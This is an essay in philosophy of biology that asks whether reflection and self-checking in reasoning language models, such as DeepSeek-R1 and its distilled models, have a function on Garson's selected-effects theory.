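Biologists say that the function of the heart is to pump blood, although it also makes a thumping sound. On a selected effects theory of function, pumping is the function because hearts spread as a result of pumping blood, while the sound was a by-product. If training selects behavior in a similar way, a model's self-checking might also have a function, such as catching errors.

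The traditional version of the theory requires reproduction, which makes it hard to apply to a language model. Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, removed this requirement in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017). On his theory, a trait's function is an activity that contributed to the trait's differential reproduction, or its differential *retention*, within a population. For example, a developing brain forms more connections between neurons than it keeps, and what a connection does can affect whether it is kept. A connection that is kept can have a function even if it never makes a copy of itself.

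Critics have objected that this account attributes functions to too many things. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, but resisting the waves is not a function of hardness. Garson replies that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting, and the rocks don't meet this condition because one rock's survival makes no difference to its neighbors'.

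GRPO meets this condition fairly well. It scores each response against the average of its group, so one response's success lowers the response weights of the others. Ways of answering also compete for probability, because a model that checks its work more often must do something else less often. The responses don't last, so what training retains must be the tendency to check. If this tendency persisted and grew because checks caught errors that would have lost the model its reward, then catching errors is its function on Garson's theory, whether or not responses replicate.

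Kang and colleagues' finding that reflection rarely corrects an answer doesn't rule this out. Most sperm never fertilize an egg, yet fertilization is still their function, because the rare successes are why there are more sperm. Correcting answers could likewise be reflection's function if the rare corrections were what made reflection more common. But if reflection spread through length bias or random drift, or because it accompanied some other useful habit, as the closing remark accompanied checks in the earlier example, it would have no function of its own, even if it later proved useful. Nobody has established why reflection spread in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so whether it has a function there remains open. The case for a function is stronger for backtracking in Gandhi and colleagues' primed Llama model.

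It is less clear whether supervised training can give a behavior a function. A model trained on a textbook full of checks will learn to write them whether or not they improve its answers. On a simple reading of Garson's theory, these checks have no error-catching function, since training did not retain them for catching errors.

The answer may change if the text comes from a model that has already gone through selection. DeepSeek sampled several responses per problem from a partly trained version of DeepSeek-R1, kept the correct ones, and included about 600,000 of them in the training text for smaller models. If checking had spread in the first model because it caught errors, the smaller models have copies of a selected behavior. A newborn animal's heart has a function because of what its ancestors' hearts did, even before it has helped that animal survive. The smaller models' checks could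 have a function for the same reason, if imitation between models counts as descent.

Even so, the copied behavior might not do what the original did. Kang and colleagues trained two models on reasoning that contained between one and six successive answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on more reflection did about 4 percentage points better on average, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Raising the share of training examples in which reflection corrected a mistake from none to all did not consistently change how often the models corrected their own mistakes.

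Ordinary supervised training might also create functions at the level of circuits inside the model. The push toward a target token shrinks as the model comes to predict that token. Once one circuit predicts it well, training strengthens other circuits less, which resembles competition within a population. If that counts as differential retention, a circuit that produces "wait" could have a function after pretraining, but the function would be to predict what people write. This reading stretches Garson's theory considerably, since nobody has identified a set of rival circuits and watched some of them survive. It would also give functions to almost anything a neural network learns.

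The difference affects whether a model's mistake counts as a malfunction. Suppose a model correctly finds that 487 + 356 is 843, writes "Wait", and changes its answer to 833. If its checking has the function of catching errors, the check has malfunctioned. If the model writes "Wait" only because the word was common in its training text, the circuit that produces it may be doing what training retained it for, since people also change right answers to wrong ones.
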